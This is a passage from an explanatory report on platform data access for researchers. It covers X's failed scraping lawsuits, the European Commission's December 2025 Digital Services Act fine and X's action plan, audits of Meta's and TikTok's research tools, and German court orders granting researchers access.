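X also sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells posts by the million. X complained that the scraping used up server capacity, the kind of harm Breyer found missing in CCDH's case. X still lost in May 2024, partly on copyright law, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. Users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X has no copyright it can use to stop others from copying them. A contract claim that has the same effect conflicts with federal copyright law.

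The copyright argument could be more useful to researchers than CCDH's victory because it doesn't depend on why someone scraped the posts, when they accepted the terms or whether they published anything critical. It would be less useful to someone who had borrowed a login.

### Do failed lawsuits still deter researchers?

The most cited evidence is the Coalition's survey, which Breyer mentioned in a footnote and the three organisations cited on appeal. Most respondents blamed the API changes for disrupting their studies, but both citations put the disrupted studies and the fear of a lawsuit in one sentence, which can suggest that the fear stopped the studies. The survey took place two months after X sued, before the dismissal, so it can't show whether the dismissal reassured anyone.

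The length of the litigation is better evidence of a deterrent. CCDH won at the first opportunity, under a law designed to end such cases quickly, but it was still defending itself more than three years after X sued. X pursued Media Matters with defamation claims in several courts for 15 months before Media Matters tried to bring the cases together in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). A research group deciding whether to scrape X has to consider whether it could afford years of litigation, even if its lawyers expect to win.

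Other researchers have faced similar pressure. Meta threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied misinformation on Facebook, and said that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. When a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed another suit against disinformation researchers in 2026, Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argued that the suit had already silenced them. Techdirt has long opposed such suits, and nobody can count the studies researchers decided not to begin. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress pass a safe harbour law protecting researchers from liability if they work in the public interest and respect users' privacy. That would address the burden of being sued more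 directly than another court victory, because companies would have much less reason to sue.

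## What must X give researchers under EU law, and has it complied?

EU law already gives researchers more than the safe harbour proposed in the United States. Since 28 August 2023, Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required X to give eligible researchers access to its public data. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, decided on 5 December 2025 that X had been breaking it from the first day, and fined the company €40 million for this breach. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out. X is also challenging the fine in court.

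### What Article 40(12) requires

The rule covers "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reported about 95 million in April 2025. A very large platform must give researchers any data the public can see in its interface, without undue delay and in real time where technically possible.

Researchers qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, can keep the data secure, and show that their project needs the data they request. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, which are large-scale harms linked to a platform, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The article explicitly includes researchers at nonprofits, whom Twitter's academic track had excluded.

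Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and its conditions are stricter. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and apply through a national regulator. That route took full effect only in October 2025, according to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026).

X treated the two provisions as one system and argued that neither was enforceable until the Commission issued detailed rules. It also argued that, without guidance, it had struck a reasonable balance of its own. The Commission replied that the law calls for such rules only for non-public data, and that Article 40(12) is clear enough to apply directly.

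### From the first inquiry to the fine

X had already closed the free academic track when the duty took effect, and for the next ten weeks it offered researchers only its commercial API. X later told the Commission that researchers could also have requested free access through a general email address for EU questions. It had never told researchers this, and it admitted that nobody had applied that way.

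The Commission asked X on 12 October 2023 how it was complying, and X put an application form online on 9 November. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. X replied on 26 September, and the Commission issued its final decision more than 14 months later.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed three fines totalling €120 million: €45 million for misleading users about what the blue "verified" checkmark means, €35 million for an inadequate advertising library, and €40 million for failing to give researchers access. Musk is personally liable for the fines together with three of his companies. The legal maximum for each fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, but the Commission set them lower, partly because the law was new and this was its first decision against a company for breaking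 it.

X defended charging researchers by arguing that paying for research data is common and that grants exist to cover it. The Commission answered that the words "shall give" rule out a fee, and that even if a fee were lawful, it could not exceed the cost of supplying the data. The grant X cited as an example would have paid for a month and a half of the Pro tier.

### Whom X turned away

By 8 May 2024, X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an acceptance rate of 4.7%. The rate alone doesn't prove a breach, because many of the applications may have been weak. X's stated reason for 123 of the rejections is better evidence. It said the applicants would not use the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU.

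The Commission listed twelve of these rejections that it considered unjustified, and checked four against X's internal notes. In one case the notes contained no argument. X objected that four cases, which the Commission had picked because they looked especially flawed, could show only isolated errors. X's objection is fair if the cases are used to estimate how often it was wrong. But X defended all four rejections with the same narrow reading of the law, which suggests that they followed from a policy.

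X read the law as requiring that the data serve the study of EU risks "directly and exclusively", and that a project on misinformation show a link to X's own design or algorithms. The Commission read "solely" as a limit on what researchers do with the data. They may not use it to train a commercial AI model, for instance, but their project can be broader than the EU. The Commission also noted that the DSA's definition of systemic risks includes risks from how people use a platform.

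Marsh and Seiling illustrate the difference with an imaginary researcher in the United States who wants to collect posts about attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, including some in the EU.

| Feature of the project | X's reading | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher works in the US | Ineligible, because access is for organisations in the EU | Irrelevant, because only the risk has to be in the EU |
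| It studies what manipulators do on X | Ineligible without a link to X's design or algorithms | Eligible, because misuse of a platform can be a systemic risk |
| It collects posts about elections outside the EU | Ineligible, because the data is not solely about EU risks | Eligible if the comparison helps explain the risk to EU elections |

The researcher would still have to meet the four conditions on independence, funding, security and need, but X would have rejected the application before those mattered.

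X rejected two applicants purely because they worked outside the EU, after asking them for extensive further information. It told the Commission that the projects lacked a connection to the EU, but its rejection letters gave the applicants' location as the reason. X also argued that favouring researchers in the EU protects personal data. The Commission noted that X sells API access to customers outside the EU, so it must already have procedures for sending data abroad.

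X also instructed staff in its internal guidelines to refuse applicants without a suitable affiliation, though Article 40(12) doesn't require one. X said there was no evidence that it had ever refused anyone for this reason. The Commission replied that it did not have to wait for X to apply an unlawful policy.

### Reviews and quotas

Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other duties, and X gave no sign that any of them knew the research field. X approved nobody until 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began. It notified nearly all the successful applicants on either 26 January or 22 April, though they had applied on different dates. Some applicants waited more than a month for a reply, while X gave them two weeks to answer its questions. Most rejections used a standard text that named a requirement without explaining how the applicant had failed to meet it,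 and came with a note that X would not read replies.

X said it answered 96.4% of applicants promptly, always told rejected applicants which requirement they had missed, and had no legal duty to say more. The Commission found that the first reply was usually a rejection or a notice that X was reviewing the application. X had a point about its legal duty, since the law doesn't explicitly require detailed reasons, but applicants can't correct an application without knowing what was wrong with it.

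X gave successful applicants free access to its Pro tier, which is limited to 1 million posts a month. X said that this was enough, since one team had asked for only 250,000, and that other platforms were stricter. But the Commission calculated that TikTok's limit of 100,000 records a day comes to 3 million a month. It also held that Article 40(12) entitles researchers to whatever their project needs, so a standard quota is lawful only if X raises it quickly when necessary. One researcher told X in March 2024 that the quota was too small, answered its questions for months, and apparently still had no decision in late September.

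The Commission did not uphold its complaint about how long access lasted, accepting that a six-month term is not a breach in itself. X had given everyone about six months, even a researcher who had asked for access until September 2026. X explained that this was an initial period and that it had since granted extensions to all four researchers who asked.

It also stopped treating three smaller complaints as grounds for a breach: the form's intrusive questions about funding, its clumsy design, and the loss of Twitter's old guidance pages. Two researchers had suspected X of using the funding questions to identify who pays for research on the platform, and X's lawsuit against CCDH made that suspicion more plausible.

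### The ban on scraping

X's terms forbid scraping without its written consent. X told the Commission that the ban was not absolute, because researchers could request an agreement, and that none had requested one. It warned that scrapers overload servers, threaten users' privacy and cost it API sales, and it argued that the DSA creates no right to scrape.

The Commission relied on recital 98, part of the law's explanatory preamble, under which platforms "should not prevent" eligible researchers from using public data. It reasoned that requiring researchers to get permission first is an undue delay, and X had never told them how to ask. It added that some research, such as studies of X's recommendation algorithm, is impossible without scraping.

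This part of the decision is more open to challenge than most, since Article 40(12) doesn't mention scraping and a recital only guides how a court reads the law. X's practical objections are weaker, because the Commission asked for an exemption only for eligible researchers, and X may still use technical checks to find and block everyone else. As Marsh and Seiling explain, a researcher could therefore start scraping without permission, but might have to prove eligibility after X blocked them.

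### Why the Pro tier undercut X's confidentiality argument

X also defended its strictness as a way to protect users. It argued that large collections of public posts can reveal sensitive patterns, and that a hostile government or a competitor might pose as a research team to get them.

But X sold the same data, at the same level of detail, to anyone who paid $5,000 a month for the Pro tier, which a hostile government could easily afford. In its standard rejection email, X even invited failed applicants to look at the paid plans, which suggests it didn't consider those applicants dangerous. Few of its rejections mentioned privacy or security. The Commission added that X could use the data-security condition to refuse a particular applicant it had doubts about.

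### The action plan

The decision gave X 90 working days, until mid-April 2026, to propose remedies. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the plan, which the Commission accepted on 16 July. X will screen applications better and faster, give eligible researchers free access, and stop prohibiting them in its terms from scraping public data. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an audit by an outside firm and carry out any recommendations. If X falls short, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of X's average daily turnover.

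The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised on 15 June that the plan was insufficient. It found the proposed changes partly adequate and the audit arrangements inadequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway and "clarified several points" that X must consider. It did not list those points in its announcement.

The Board's doubts are serious because the plan depends heavily on the audit. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) warn that an auditor might check only that X has a form, a fee waiver and a new contract. Auditors have mostly done such procedural checks in the DSA's yearly audits of how platforms handle systemic risks. X received the only critical report in the first round of those audits, and then changed auditors.

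### What researchers may find once admitted

Bekavac and Palmieri tested how much data approved researchers can get from Instagram through parent company Meta's Content Library, and from TikTok through its Research API. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran accounts that posed as ordinary users and recorded every post the two platforms recommended to them. They then requested those same posts through the research tools.

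Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. New posts took up to four days to appear in the tools, so researchers never received Stories and live streams that disappear after 24 hours. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, as did about twice that share of political posts. Some had already reached millions of views.

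The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok sent 186 data fields to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers, and Instagram sent 236 to the browser but only 100 to researchers. The missing fields included labels showing that the platform had moderated a post, reduced its reach or marked it as AI-generated. Meta also allowed only 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

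A platform could therefore admit every eligible researcher and still withhold much of the data they need. In its plan, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase, and the DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" either. Bekavac and Palmieri want the latter term to include everything a platform recommends to users, and want the auditor to compare the data available through X's API with what users see.

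Their figures don't apply directly to X. The old academic track had no follower threshold, and Pfeffer and colleagues tested its archive search and found it complete. Missing labels are a more likely problem. X has admitted that its API doesn't cover all public data, and the Commission found that the API omitted warnings on sensitive content and notices that X had restricted engagement with a post.

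Researchers can discover such gaps only by collecting posts independently, as Bekavac and Palmieri did, so the promise on scraping may be the most valuable part of the plan. X would no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape, but it has not ruled out blocking them.

### The German lawsuits

Researchers have also gone to court. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit that studies public debate about politics, sued X on 4 February 2025 with the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal organisation. They sought access to data on posts that might influence Germany's coming election. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide it, Euronews (2025) reported. After a further ruling in May, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) wrote that the case "opens the door" to similar suits in national courts.

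Democracy Reporting International sued X again when it refused to provide data for a study of foreign interference and bot networks before Hungary's parliamentary election. On 17 February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give the nonprofit API access without a quota until 30 June, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). Hausfeld, the law firm that represented the nonprofit, presents the ruling in *Data access under the DSA* as recognising an individual right that researchers can enforce in German courts.

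For research on an election, a court can be far more useful than the Commission, which took two years to reach a decision after opening proceedings. But the February 2026 order helped only one organisation, for a little over four months, and few research groups have lawyers ready to sue. A German order also doesn't bind courts in other EU countries.

### The censorship objection and the challenge to the fine

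The decision became public because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a partly redacted copy on X on 28 January 2026. They said they had obtained it by subpoena and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision". Their accompanying report described the data X had to share as "coveted" internal data.

Marsh and Seiling reply that this part of the decision concerns only publicly visible data, which X was selling to anyone through the Pro tier. It doesn't require X to remove or demote any posts. The Commission values the research partly because it informs regulators, so a critic could still object that the research may help them press X over what its users say. That objection applies to other articles of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission opened proceedings against X under those articles too, but this decision doesn't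 rule on them.

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court, its second-highest court, to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to intervene on their side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). A Commission spokesman responded that the Commission had "a very solid case". Under the decision, X must pay the fines provisionally or provide a financial guarantee while the case continues. If the court annuls the decision, the action plan will lose its legal basis, but Article 40(12) will remain in force. Democracy Reporting International won its first order under that article ten months before the Commission fined X.
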